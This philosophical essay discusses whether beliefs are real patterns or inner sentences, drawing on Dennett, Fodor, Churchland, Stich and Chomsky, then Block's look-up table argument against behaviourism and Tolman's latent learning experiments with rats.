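If beliefs need not match anything in particular inside the head, they may be just a convenient way of talking rather than something real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares them with centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it has a definite position, and engineers must take it into account to keep what they build from falling over. He then offers a general test for whether a pattern is real.

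Dennett printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. The rule for each row was ten black dots, then ten white, alternating to make five black bars, but he let random noise change some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). When the noise has changed only a few dots, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

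How many bits the rule saves depends on the noise. If noise flips a fraction p of the dots at random, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is about 73 bits if 1% of the dots have flipped and about 730 if 25% have, although the bars are still easy to see at 25%. If half the dots have flipped, the exceptions need the full 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. By Dennett's test the pattern is then gone, even though the same program printed the frame.

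Dennett thought that descriptions of people's beliefs and desires compress their behaviour in the same way. He imagined Martians who can predict exactly how every particle in a stockbroker's body will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they may not notice that the market would have responded in much the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements of his fingers and vocal cords, or if a different broker had placed it. If so, they have missed a real pattern, which we describe by saying that someone wanted to buy the shares.

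Fodor would say that the pattern must come from a matching arrangement of sentences in the brain. Dennett used his dots to show that it need not. He scattered black dots around five centres, which blurred the edges of the bars. Then he repeatedly placed a tiny window at random on the frame and gave all the dots inside it the majority colour. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no part of the process contained an instruction to draw a bar.

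He suspected that language has a similar effect on beliefs. A customer asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer never had a number in mind, but once he gives one, he seems to have wanted exactly that many. Words are separate and definite, so putting a belief or desire into words can make it look more definite than it is.

None of this shows that Fodor was wrong. In 1981 Dennett expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, because the brain somehow deals with an enormous range of situations using a limited number of cells, and language was the only known model of a system that could represent so much so compactly. But he insisted that the success of the intentional stance and the existence of inner sentences are separate empirical claims, and that only the success of the stance is beyond serious doubt.

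Dennett also held that two observers might interpret the same woman differently, predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, and still disagree about what she will do on an important occasion. Each would treat their own failed predictions as noise, and there might be no further fact about which of them had found her real beliefs. This conclusion applies Quine's indeterminacy thesis to belief. Fodor could not accept it. If her brain contained sentences of the kind he described, they could show that one observer was right, so Dennett's conclusion depends on there being none that settle the matter.

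### Explaining and explaining away

Dennett agreed with Skinner that a theory that calls some event in the brain a message must explain what reads the message, and that if the reader is as intelligent as the person, the theory has explained nothing. Dennett called positing such a reader taking out a loan of intelligence. In his view, Skinner and Quine refused all such loans, but a psychologist may take one as long as the theory eventually replaces the intelligent reader with simple mechanisms. The rule for writing down "Q" is a small example of such a replacement.

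Skinner also thought that once we know the mechanical cause of some behaviour, we can no longer explain it by what the agent believed and wanted. In *Skinner Skinned* (1978), an essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett argued that Skinner was confusing explaining something with explaining it away.

The wasp *Sphex* shows why the confusion is tempting. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she puts it back at the entrance and checks again. In one trial a wasp did this forty times. Most people who learn this stop thinking that she checks the burrow for a reason.

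Skinner got a similar effect when he showed students a pigeon learning to turn in circles. They said that it expected food, and he offered a simpler account. But Dennett pointed out that Skinner's account undermines the students' description because it is simple, not because it is mechanical. If Skinner had given them hundreds of pages about complex machinery inside the pigeon, they would have concluded that the bird was rather clever. A chess computer has a complete mechanical explanation, and it still works out which move is best.

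Human behaviour often cannot be explained in the simple way. Dennett imagined being robbed for the first time in his life. He hands over his wallet, although nobody has ever rewarded him for doing so. If he had been threatened before, he had probably learned to apologise for something he had said. Skinner could only assume that the robbery resembled some past situation, much as he assumed that some property of the painting prompted the word "Dutch". Skinner would have a better case if people still handed over their wallets after the robber had shown that his gun was empty.

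Dennett made the same point with two chess programs that adjust themselves as they play. They play each other all night, and nobody records the games. In the morning, a human player can still predict many of their moves by looking for good ones. Skinner's method needs the history of reinforcement, which is lost. Skinner could also predict the moves by looking for good ones, and then infer that the night's games must have reinforced something similar, but this inference would add nothing to the prediction.

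A behaviourist can answer that a lost history is still the cause, just as a geologist may be sure that a glacier shaped a valley without having seen it. That is true, but geologists can say what marks a glacier leaves. Dennett argued that all the possible histories have only one thing in common: they taught the agent something, such as that the robber will shoot unless he gets the wallet. Skinner cannot say this without the vocabulary of content that he wanted to avoid.

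### Eliminative materialism

Paul Churchland agreed with Fodor that talk of belief and desire is a theory about what happens inside people, but he thought the theory was probably false. In a 1981 paper, he argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning, that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits badly with neuroscience. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, then concluded that it didn't exist. Churchland expected scientists to conclude the same about beliefs, a view known as eliminative materialism.

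Some critics replied that the view defeats itself, since Churchland apparently believes that there are no beliefs. He answered that this objection assumes the theory he was questioning, like arguing that anyone who denies vital spirits must be dead. His answer seems right, but the failures of everyday psychology that he listed are less damaging than they look. A theory of why people take umbrellas need not explain why they sleep, and Churchland himself praised how well everyday psychology predicts behaviour.

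Dennett replied that neuroscience will eventually predict some behaviour that the intentional stance gets wrong. But if a neuroscientist needs vast amounts of data and calculation to predict that someone will duck when a brick comes towards them, people will have good reason to keep the easier method and accept some mistakes. This reply answers Churchland if beliefs are patterns of the kind Dennett described. It supports Fodor less, because a useful pattern in behaviour could exist without inner sentences.

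Stephen Stich criticised the concept of belief on different grounds in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He described Mrs T, an old woman with severe memory loss who would still say that President McKinley had been assassinated. She could not say what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was dead. It seems wrong to say that she believed he had been assassinated, and almost as wrong to pick a date when she stopped believing it.

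Stich thought we decide such cases by how closely the other person resembles us, which is a poor basis for a science. He suggested that psychologists could accept inner sentences but describe them only by their form and causes. This is awkward for Fodor, whose own account says that inner sentences have their effects because of their form. Fodor could reply that we need content to state some generalisations, for example that people who think it will rain tend to take umbrellas, however their brains encode the thought.

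Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that connectionist networks made the case against belief stronger. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism. It runs as follows:

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete" states that have content and cause behaviour. A person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest, and can act on one while another plays no part.
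2. In some connectionist models of memory, no separate part stores a single belief. Each connection helps to store many pieces of information, and each piece depends on many connections.
3. So if human memory works like these models, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them.

They illustrated the second step with a small network trained to judge whether simple sentences such as "dogs have fur" were true. It learned to answer correctly, but no connection was responsible for just one sentence. When they trained another network on the same sentences and one more, its connections had quite different strengths from those of the first.

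Suppose the woman thinks it will rain and also remembers that a friend wants the umbrella back. We ordinarily assume she could take it because of the rain alone, even though she has both reasons. But if the same connections store both pieces of information and are all active whenever she acts, it is not clear what would make it true that she acted for only one reason.

One reply is that a belief might be the pattern of activity that occurs when the network processes a sentence, since different sentences produce different patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answered that people keep their beliefs when they are not thinking about them, whereas the patterns come and go. The philosopher Andy Clark developed a better reply, that states can be separate at one level of description and not at another. For example, a computer may scatter a file across a disk, but one can still delete that file and keep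 the others. Looking at a network's connections one at a time would not reveal whether it has states that are separate in this way.

Dennett could also say that the woman took the umbrella because of the rain if she would have left it at home on a dry day. This works in many cases without any separate inner part. It fails when either of two reasons would have been enough, since removing just one would not have changed what she did. Dennett would probably say that there may be no fact about which reason moved her, whereas common sense assumes that there is one. So the argument is right that common sense makes this assumption, although we could perhaps give it up without giving up beliefs.

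The argument is also conditional. When Stich restated it in a reply to Clark, he claimed only that certain sorts of connectionist model conflict with our ordinary conception of belief. A small network trained on a few sentences is weak evidence about human memory. Ramsey points out in *Belief and Cognitive Architecture* that Fodor used one theory of the mind's inner organisation to defend belief, while Ramsey and Stich used another to attack it. All three assumed that beliefs exist only if the mind has the right inner organisation, an assumption Dennett rejected.

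Stich later gave up the inference that if a theory about beliefs is mistaken, there are no beliefs. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he accepted that people can be badly wrong about something that exists. The stars, for example, existed even though ancient astronomers were wrong about almost everything to do with them.

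## Chomsky's critique of both sides

Fodor and Dennett defended everyday explanation by belief and desire, and Churchland expected science to overthrow it. Chomsky thought that a science of the mind could proceed without defending or overthrowing it. He posited far more inner structure than any behaviourist would accept, but denied that the science of that structure needs beliefs, reference or content. He developed this position mainly in essays of the 1990s, some of which appear in *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000). *Chomsky and His Critics* (Antony and Hornstein 2003) collects essays on his work by philosophers and cognitive scientists, with his replies.

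### I-language

English speakers know that "the candidates wanted each other to win" means that each candidate wanted the other to win. They also know that "the candidates wanted me to vote for each other" is not a proper way of saying that each wanted me to vote for the other. Parents don't teach this, and children probably hear very little that would reveal it. Chomsky explains this knowledge by proposing that people have a faculty of language, a part of the brain whose initial state depends largely on their genes. As a child hears speech, the faculty passes through a series of states, each of which he calls an I-language.

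An I-language is a procedure that generates expressions. Each expression is a pair of inner structures, one for the systems that produce and recognise speech and one for the systems of thought. The "I" stands for internal, individual and intensional. An I-language is intensional because it is a particular procedure rather than the set of expressions it generates, so two people could in principle have different I-languages that generate the same expressions. Chomsky introduced the term in the 1980s because he had confused readers by using "grammar" both for the state in a speaker's head and for a linguist's theory of that state. He then used "grammar" only for the theory.

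Quine and Sellars both started from language as something a community shares. For Chomsky, "English" and "Chinese" are convenient labels that explain nothing, and two neighbours understand each other because their I-languages are similar. He also held that what makes something an I-language does not depend on its surroundings, including the rest of the body. If another creature had the same brain state as a human speaker but used it for moving around, it would have the same I-language without ever speaking.

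### Methodological dualism

Many philosophers objected that speakers are not aware of any such procedure. John Searle held that a theory may attribute knowledge to people only if they could in principle become conscious of it. Quine distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule, as a planet's orbit fits Kepler's laws, from behaviour guided by a rule. He thought a rule could guide only someone who applied it consciously.

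Chomsky saw such objections as signs of methodological dualism, a habit he criticised in *Naturalism and Dualism in the Study of Language and Mind* (1994). A methodological dualist may reject the traditional dualist's view that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body, but still holds the study of the mind to philosophical standards that nobody applies to other sciences. Chomsky recommended studying the mind like anything else, by building the best explanatory theories we can and hoping to connect them eventually with the rest of science.

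Chomsky often compared linguistics with chemistry. Nineteenth-century chemists attributed structures to benzene and sulphuric acid long before physicists could explain them, and well into the twentieth century some scientists regarded these structures as mere devices for calculating reactions. Physics and chemistry were unified only in the 1930s, after physics had changed radically. Similarly, biologists held that an insect finds its way by keeping a running total of its movements, even though, as Chomsky noted in his reply to Rey, nobody yet understood how a nervous system does even simple arithmetic.

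The comparison is a good answer to Searle, since nobody requires insects to be conscious of their calculations. But some doubts about inner rules are ordinary scientific ones. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that true theories can contain elements that are only part of the notation. Geographers use lines of longitude to locate the Mississippi, but the lines are not real in the way the river is. A grammar raises the same problem, because we need to know which of its parts describe something real and which are only notation.

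Chomsky accepted that this was a fair question, but answered that geographers can choose a different grid without changing any prediction, whereas a linguist who changes a principle of grammar may have to change predictions about other sentences, other languages, or how children learn to speak. This is a good reason to take such principles seriously, but it doesn't help us choose between two grammars that make the same predictions.

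### Bodies after Newton

Chisholm used Brentano's thesis to argue against physicalism, while Fodor wanted to show how a physical thing could have beliefs. Chomsky thought neither had a clear problem to work on, because nobody since Newton had been able to say what "physical" means.

Descartes had a definite concept of bodies as machines whose parts act on each other only by contact. He argued that no machine could reason as people do, and concluded that the mind must be something else. Newton then showed that bodies attract each other across empty space, which is impossible for a machine of that kind. Chomsky described this as "exorcizing the machine" while leaving the ghost, the mind, unaffected. Long before Chomsky, John Locke had similarly argued that if God gave motion effects that we cannot conceive motion producing, he might also have given matter the ability to think.

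Chomsky argued that people have since used "physical" loosely for whatever they more or less understand. If scientists come to understand thought, they will call that physical too, so calling the mind physical tells us very little. This leaves the ordinary scientific problem of connecting a theory of I-language with a theory of the brain. Chomsky warned that the theory of the brain might have to change first, as physics did before it could account for chemistry. He also thought that people might never solve the problem. In *Language and Interpretation* (1992), he remarked that we should not be surprised if we can ask questions we cannot answer.

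Chomsky's account of Newton removes one reason for banning mental states from science in advance. But it doesn't solve the puzzle about intentionality, which we can state without using the word "physical". The philosopher Georges Rey, in Antony and Hornstein's volume, asks what two things must have in common for both to represent Vienna, if we can't mention content in our answer. It might be a molecular structure, a disposition to behave in a certain way, or a causal relation to the city. Rey thinks the main difficulty is that we don't know which discoveries would be relevant.

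### Representation without an object

Chomsky replied that linguists and vision scientists do not need to answer it, because their theories do not refer to content. The theories constantly refer to representations, but he thought philosophers had misunderstood the word.

Chomsky said that linguists use the word "representation" as neuroscientists did in describing one experiment. They connected a young animal's optic nerve to its auditory pathway, and the auditory cortex gradually took on what they called a representation normally found in the visual cortex. They meant a structure in the brain that the animal uses in seeing. This structure does not picture anything, and Chomsky contrasted it with a photograph, which represents a landscape by picturing it.

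Chomsky made the same point about theories of vision, using work by the psychologist Shimon Ullman on how people see shape from motion. An experimenter can flash a series of patterns so that a viewer sees a rotating cube, although there is no cube. A real cube could produce the same experience, and so in principle could direct stimulation of the optic nerve. Ullman's theory describes the viewer's inner structures and how the visual system derives them, and it applies whether or not a cube is there. Biologists studying vision in frogs likewise don't have to decide whether a certain state of the frog's brain means "fly" or "moving dot".

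Chomsky treated the elements on the sound side of a spoken expression as instructions to the vocal organs. One such element is voicing, which distinguishes "b" from "p". The resulting noise varies greatly with the circumstances, and phoneticians do not look for a single external thing that the element stands for. Linguists also posit silent elements, such as the trace after "read" in "which book did you read?", and it is even harder to say what noise a trace could represent.

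### London, water and belief

In a 1992 essay, Chomsky argued against the natural view that words, at least, represent things, as "London" seems to represent London. *Chomsky 1992 (part 1)*, by the linguist Greg Kobele, discusses the essay passage by passage. If London were completely destroyed and then rebuilt further up the Thames a thousand years later, in some circumstances we would still call it London. We can also say that the book a man is writing will weigh at least five pounds if it is ever published, which treats the same book as both a work he is composing and a physical object. Chomsky thought it hard to see how a science could posit anything with all the properties we give to cities and books.

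Chomsky did not deny that cities exist or that people talk about them. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he said that people use words to refer to things, and that the idea that words themselves refer to things is a technical one that still needs an explanation. He thought that saying the word "water" refers to water explains nothing about meaning, just as telling a phonetician that each word has a "phonetic value", namely its sound, would explain nothing about speech.

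Linguists seem to rely on reference in some explanations. In "he thinks the young man is a genius", "he" cannot be the young man, but in "the young man thinks he is a genius" it can. Linguists usually explain this by stating when two expressions can refer to the same thing. In the passage Kobele discusses in *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, Chomsky observes that the pattern stays the same if we replace "the young man" with "the average man", although there is no such person. He concludes that the explanation relates expressions only to further structures in the speaker's head and is really a form of syntax.

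Putnam had argued for a stronger link between words and the world. He imagined a planet exactly like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has an exact double on that planet. According to Putnam, they refer to different liquids when they say "water", even though nothing in their heads is relevantly different. Chomsky objected that "reference" is a technical term here, and that we have no intuitions about technical terms. We do have ordinary judgements about what Oscar is referring to, but they vary with the circumstances. Kobele points out that Putnam could have asked, in plain English, what Oscar is talking about. That seems right, but our judgements about that vary with the circumstances too.

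These examples make a good case that our everyday concepts are unsuitable for science as they stand. A geographer who wants to count Londoners has to draw a boundary, because the word "London" does not specify one. But geographers draw such boundaries and then make discoveries about cities. A science of language might likewise use a more precise concept in place of reference, even if "London" names nothing that physicists would recognise.

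Chomsky expected science to have no more use for the concept of belief than for the concept of a desk. Whether something is a desk or a hard bed depends partly on what its maker intended, so nobody looks for laws of nature about desks, even though desks exist. In an example much like the woman with the umbrella, he noted that nobody discovered by experiment that if Jones believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, he will take an umbrella, other things being equal. Chomsky thought this statement was an informal way of presenting what Jones does as reasonable and had little to do with causes in the scientific sense. He thought it quite likely that we would always learn more about how people think and feel from novels and history than from science.

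In a 2007 paper, the philosopher John Collins called this kind of view meta-scientific eliminativism. Churchland thought everyday psychology was a failed theory. Collins argued that the sciences generally advance by leaving everyday understanding behind, so we should not expect talk of beliefs to reveal how the mind works, however much we need it to deal with each other. He found the same view in Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner, which is usually taken as a defence of mental vocabulary because Chomsky complains there that "X is reinforced by Y" is a disguise for "X wants Y". On Collins's reading, Chomsky was objecting that Skinner's theory was everyday psychology in disguise, and everyday psychology would be no better as science without the disguise. This reading fits what Chomsky later wrote to Place, but his complaint in the review also makes sense if "wants" is a good scientific term.

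The philosopher Frances Egan asked why scientists could not use a concept that is part of common sense. Chomsky agreed that they could. The idea that bodies act only by contact is also part of common sense, and it could have turned out to be true. So his rejection of belief as a scientific concept is a prediction based on the history of science, and a successful psychology of belief would prove it wrong.

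### Egan on what a computation is for

In her chapter of the same volume, Egan agrees with much of this. Her main example is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. The filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes ∇²G ∗ I. Here I is the pattern of intensities, G is a bell-shaped function that blurs the pattern slightly, and ∇² adds up second derivatives, so the result passes through zero roughly where the intensity changes fastest, which is often at the edge of an object. The same device could be part of an auditory system, because the mathematics would be the same if the numbers had nothing to do with light. Egan concludes that the device is no more essentially visual than an I-language is essentially linguistic.

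Egan disagrees with Chomsky about whether the explanation can stop at the formula. Marr wanted to explain how people see, and the formula does not explain why computing it contributes to seeing. For that, we have to add that certain structures the system builds normally occur when there is a change in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance in front of the eyes. Egan treats content as an interpretation of this kind, which she later called a gloss. In other surroundings the same structures might have a different content or none, but the interpretation connects the mathematics with the ability the theory is supposed to explain. It also helps to explain why an animal usually finds its way around and why it sometimes makes mistakes.

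Chomsky replied that psychologists of perception want one theory that covers both normal sight and the odd cases they study in the laboratory, such as flashing lights that seem to move and drawings that look both flat and deep. He thought a notion of content based on normal surroundings would help little with this. He also said that when we describe a visual system as failing, we are applying a standard of our own that plays no part in the science.

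But Egan can account for these cases. The flashes produce a structure that a solid object would normally produce, which is why we call the result an illusion. She has more difficulty showing what content adds to the facts about which structures normally occur with which objects. If a biologist has already said that a certain structure usually occurs when there is an edge nearby, and that the animal uses it to guide its steps, it isn't obvious what we learn from being told that the structure also represents the edge. But Chomsky admits that a theory of inner computation cannot by itself explain how the animal interacts with the things around it, so he needs to show that a science can explain this without content.

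### Rey's dilemma

Egan thinks we use content to interpret a computation that we can identify without it. Rey suspects that Chomsky's linguistics has depended on content from the start. In 1965 Chomsky wrote that a child learning a language needs a way to represent incoming signals, a range of possible hypotheses about the language, and a method for selecting one that is compatible with the data. Rey points out that only something with content can be compatible with evidence. In 1980 Chomsky compared the speaker to a missile that computes its path using a representation of physical laws, as opposed to one that merely obeys those laws.

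He therefore presents Chomsky with a dilemma. If linguistics needs states with content, Chomsky should explain what he takes content to be. If it does not, he should restate his theory without words like "hypothesis" and "information", and explain why the language faculty is part of the mind when the digestive system is not.

Chomsky replied that he had used these words only to introduce the problem informally and they do not appear in his solution. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz wrote about innate "working hypotheses" in animals, he did not mean that a duckling considers the proposition that the first thing it sees is its mother. In technical work, "Jones knows English" becomes a statement about the state of Jones's language faculty. Chomsky said he had no idea what would make something genuinely part of the mind.

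Rey had partly anticipated this answer. In Chomsky's later theories, a child's language faculty has fixed principles and some open settings, such as whether the main word of a phrase comes first. Hearing speech determines these settings. Speech might then trigger language learning as an infection triggers immunity, without being evidence for anything. Rey doubts this because what children acquire matches what they hear. Children who hear French acquire French, and hearing phrases with the main word first leads to a setting that puts the main word first. But antibodies also match the microbes that trigger them, and nobody concludes that antibodies are about microbes. A match between input and output is therefore not enough to show that the process depends on content.

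Hearing is a better example for Rey. People hear a stream of noise as containing noun phrases, although noun phrases do not seem to share any physical property that sets them apart from other noises. Rey concludes that the hearer must represent the noises as noun phrases. In *Representation of Language* (2020), he went further and argued that the noise contains no words or phrases at all. On this view, our minds represent words that are not there, much as people see a bright triangle between three notched discs when nobody has drawn one.

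If Rey is right, Chomsky cannot get rid of content just by showing that nothing outside the head corresponds to an inner structure, because, as Brentano pointed out, people can think about things that do not exist. Chomsky can still say that the noise causes a structure to form in the brain, and that calling this structure a representation of a noun phrase adds nothing.

To show that representational content adds something, Rey needs a generalisation about hearing that depends on what the structures represent and that nobody could state just as well in terms of their form and causes. He admits that nothing like Newton's laws is available for representation. He also accepts that form does not generally determine content, since two computers could go through the same steps while one represents a war and the other a game of chess. Chomsky, in turn, has to show that a theory written entirely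 in terms of form can explain how a hearer gets from a noise to the right structure, and he says much less about this than about the structures themselves.

### What a grammar describes

The philosopher Michael Devitt, in *Ignorance of Language* (2006), went further and argued that linguistics should be understood as the study of the sentences people produce, not of the mind. He distinguished the two as one would distinguish a theory of horseshoes from a theory of the blacksmith's skill. He thought Chomsky was most naturally read as saying that speakers have something like an unconscious belief about the rules of their language, which are represented in their language faculty. Devitt called this the Representational Thesis and found no evidence for it. He argued that although a bee may well represent where the food is, there is little reason to think that it represents the rules of its dance.

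Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, replies that Devitt is attacking a view Chomsky does not hold. For Chomsky, speakers do not have beliefs about the rules, because knowing a language is having its rules in one's head. Slezak compares this with Descartes's suggestion that the mind judges an object's distance by a calculation like a surveyor's, based on the distance between the eyes and the direction each points. Descartes did not mean that people who judge distances have theorems written in their brains.

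Slezak also argues that Devitt's alternative turns into Chomsky's theory. People will only ever utter a finite number of sentences, so Devitt has to include sentences that they could have uttered but never did. To specify these, he needs rules that generate them. If everyone were prevented from speaking, they would still have an ability that linguists would want to explain. And a noise is a sentence only because people treat it as one, just as a piece of wood is a bishop only because people use it in chess. Devitt has to show that linguists can say what makes a noise a noun phrase without describing the minds of the people who use it.

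Slezak reports that Devitt replied, in their correspondence, by asking how a grammar can be about the speaker's mind if it shows only that something in the speaker respects the rules. Slezak answers that we can describe what a system computes without knowing how its parts do it, much as we can describe a program without describing the machine that runs it. He adds that a system that embodies a set of rules also represents them.

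Slezak seems to be right about what Chomsky meant, since Chomsky says much the same in his reply to Rey. But it is not always clear which rules a system embodies. One calculator might add numbers by carrying digits, while another looks up the answers in a large table. Both give the right sums for numbers in the table, but only the first has a procedure for carrying. To show that speakers are more like the first calculator, Slezak needs evidence about how they arrive at their sentences.

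## Whether dispositions are enough

Two calculators that add in different ways can have the same dispositions. If dispositions are enough for a science of behaviour, scientists can ignore this difference and whatever goes on inside a rat or a speaker. Philosophers attacked this idea by asking what mental words mean, and psychologists, some of them behaviourists, tested it on rats.

### The circle of belief and desire

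Suppose a logical behaviourist says that to believe it will rain is to be disposed to take an umbrella when going out. On a hot day, someone may believe it will rain and still leave her umbrella behind because she would enjoy getting wet. So the behaviourist says instead that she believes it will rain if she is disposed to take an umbrella when she wants to stay dry. The definition of a belief now mentions a desire. If wanting to stay dry is in turn defined as being disposed to take an umbrella when one believes it will rain, each definition depends on the other.

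Her other beliefs matter too. She will leave the umbrella if she thinks it is broken or thinks a friend is waiting outside with a car. Chisholm and the philosopher Peter Geach both published this objection in 1957. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), called it probably the most influential argument against behaviourism. Describing what someone does as a particular behaviour can also involve referring to its mental cause. Block points out elsewhere that the motions of throwing something could, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get ants off.

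A behaviourist can reply by defining all the mental states at once. Roughly, the woman has one state that grey skies tend to produce and another that past soakings tend to produce. Together they make her take the umbrella, but if a wish to get wet replaced the second state, she would leave the umbrella behind. A full definition would continue like this for every state she could be in, and would define every mental word it used. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tolman and the psychologist Clark Hull openly accepted this kind of interdependence, and Ryle's account of belief seems to allow for it.

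The circle is then harmless, but the definition now requires her to have at least two states that together produce her behaviour, which is close to functionalism. A behaviourist may still refuse to say anything more about those states, though according to the encyclopedia, many people find the remaining position too boring to bother with.

Dennett does not need such a definition, because he ascribed beliefs and desires together from the start and never promised to avoid terms for mental content.

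### Pain without pain behaviour

Putnam imagined super-Spartans, who feel pain and dislike it as much as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they will still say calmly that they are in pain. He then imagined a stricter community whose members will not admit even that. They hide their pain by "a great effort of will" for what they consider important ideological reasons. If such people are possible, someone can be in pain without being disposed to show it. Conversely, a perfect pretender would be disposed to act as if in pain without feeling any.

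The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the super-Spartan is a harder case for a behaviourist than the paralysed man. We can say that a paralysed man would groan if his nerves were working, and describe the damage to his nerves in physical terms. But if we say that a super-Spartan would groan if he had no reason to keep quiet, we bring his beliefs and desires into the definition of pain, and so we are again defining one mental term by using others.

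Skinner could answer that these people are silent because of years of training, and would groan without it. This seems right about any real stoic. Putnam ruled out this reply by supposing that after millions of years their children are born already speaking and sharing the adults' outlook.

A follower of Dennett would ask what else the pain does. If super-Spartans dislike pain, they should prefer the cooler of two pan handles when nobody is watching, and a toothache might slow their arithmetic. If the supposed pain affected nothing they did, one could reasonably doubt that it was pain. So the example refutes a definition of pain by its usual outward signs, but it gives little reason to think that pain could have no effect on behaviour.

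### The look-up table

Block noticed that neither objection refutes the claim that behaving intelligently is enough for being intelligent. People can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it. He therefore built the strongest behaviourist account he could, defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" over "disposition" so that a genius who is paralysed or playing dumb would still count as intelligent. He didn't let human judges decide whether something is intelligent, because a two-hundred-line program that answered key words such as "father" with stock questions had fooled people in short conversations.

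He then described a machine that meets this standard. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A visitor types a remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the visitor replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on. The programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

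Block thought this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. On this view, some ways of producing replies do not count as thinking, but intelligent creatures need not all think as we do.

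No one could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but a visitor may type nonsense, and the machine must respond sensibly. At one bit per atom, the list would take up more than a tenth of the atoms in the Earth and cover only a sentence or two of conversation. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block roughly estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, counting only meaningful sentences.

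Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The reply succeeds against that claim, but it is much weaker against the more modest claim that, in our world, an hour of sensible conversation is excellent evidence of intelligence, since nothing that fits inside a skull could manage it by looking up the answers. Block suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as storing shared openings only once and limiting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English. But 850 words still give about 4 × 10⁵⁸ strings of twenty words, and he admitted that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

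Block reports that Dennett made a related objection at a conference in 1978, proposing that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the replies are produced internally. He added that human brains, too, may only postpone the explosion for long enough.

Block is right that this is a concession, but it is a small one, because the size of a speaker's head rules out the table, and we can see that size without opening the head. The speaker must produce replies from something far more compact than a list of them, as Chomsky had said about sentences, though it remains open what that something is.

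*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers behaviourists another reply by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it is not intelligent. One might, for example, ask it about this morning's news. Block replied that someone like Robinson Crusoe could be intelligent without knowing the news. The machine could also discuss the news after the visitor had typed it in, because its list includes conversations in which visitors do that. A question about something outside the text, such as how long the visitor had paused, would be harder. Block answered this by extending the list to cover every possible pattern of sensory stimulation, which makes it vastly bigger but no less conceivable.

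Skinner could dismiss much of this, because he was not trying to define mental words. But experiments can test his claim that psychologists can leave inner causes out of their explanations.

### Learning without reward

Stimulus-response psychologists held that learning strengthens connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman, also a behaviourist, thought the comparison left out the animal. *Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a former student's memory of a lecture in which Tolman said that an O, for organism, had to go between the S (stimulus) and the R (response). He added that the R should be a B, for behaviour, because animals perform acts rather than muscle twitches.

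In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end every day. A second group first found food on the seventh day, and a third group on the third day. Before they found food, the second and third groups made nearly as many errors as when they started. On the day after their first meal in the maze, their errors dropped sharply.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 in a maze with fourteen choice points. One group of hungry rats always found food, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* charts the three groups' progress over 22 days. The rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those that had found it every day (Macmillan, *Latent learning of a maze*). Tolman called their earlier learning "latent learning".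 He concluded that reward affects whether an animal uses what it has learned, rather than whether it learns (Ormrod, 2008).

The speed of the change is hard for a simple theory of reinforcement to explain. Only one meal came between the poor run on day 11 and the good run on day 12. The run before that meal included wrong turns, which the food should have strengthened along with the right ones. And on day 12 the rats had to choose correctly at the first junction before they reached any more food.

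Defenders of reinforcement replied that the unfed rats had received some reward all along, since the experimenters took them out of the maze at the end of each run. This could have built up the right habits, which the food then brought into the open. The reply is a fair one, and the experiments do not prove that rats learn without any reward at all. But it separates how well a rat has learned a route from how inclined it is to take it. In Hull's later theory, the tendency to respond depends roughly on a product,

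E = H × D × K,

where H is the strength of the habit, D is drive (hunger, for instance) and K is the incentive. Before the rats find food, K is close to zero, so a strong habit hardly shows. One good meal raises K and reveals it.

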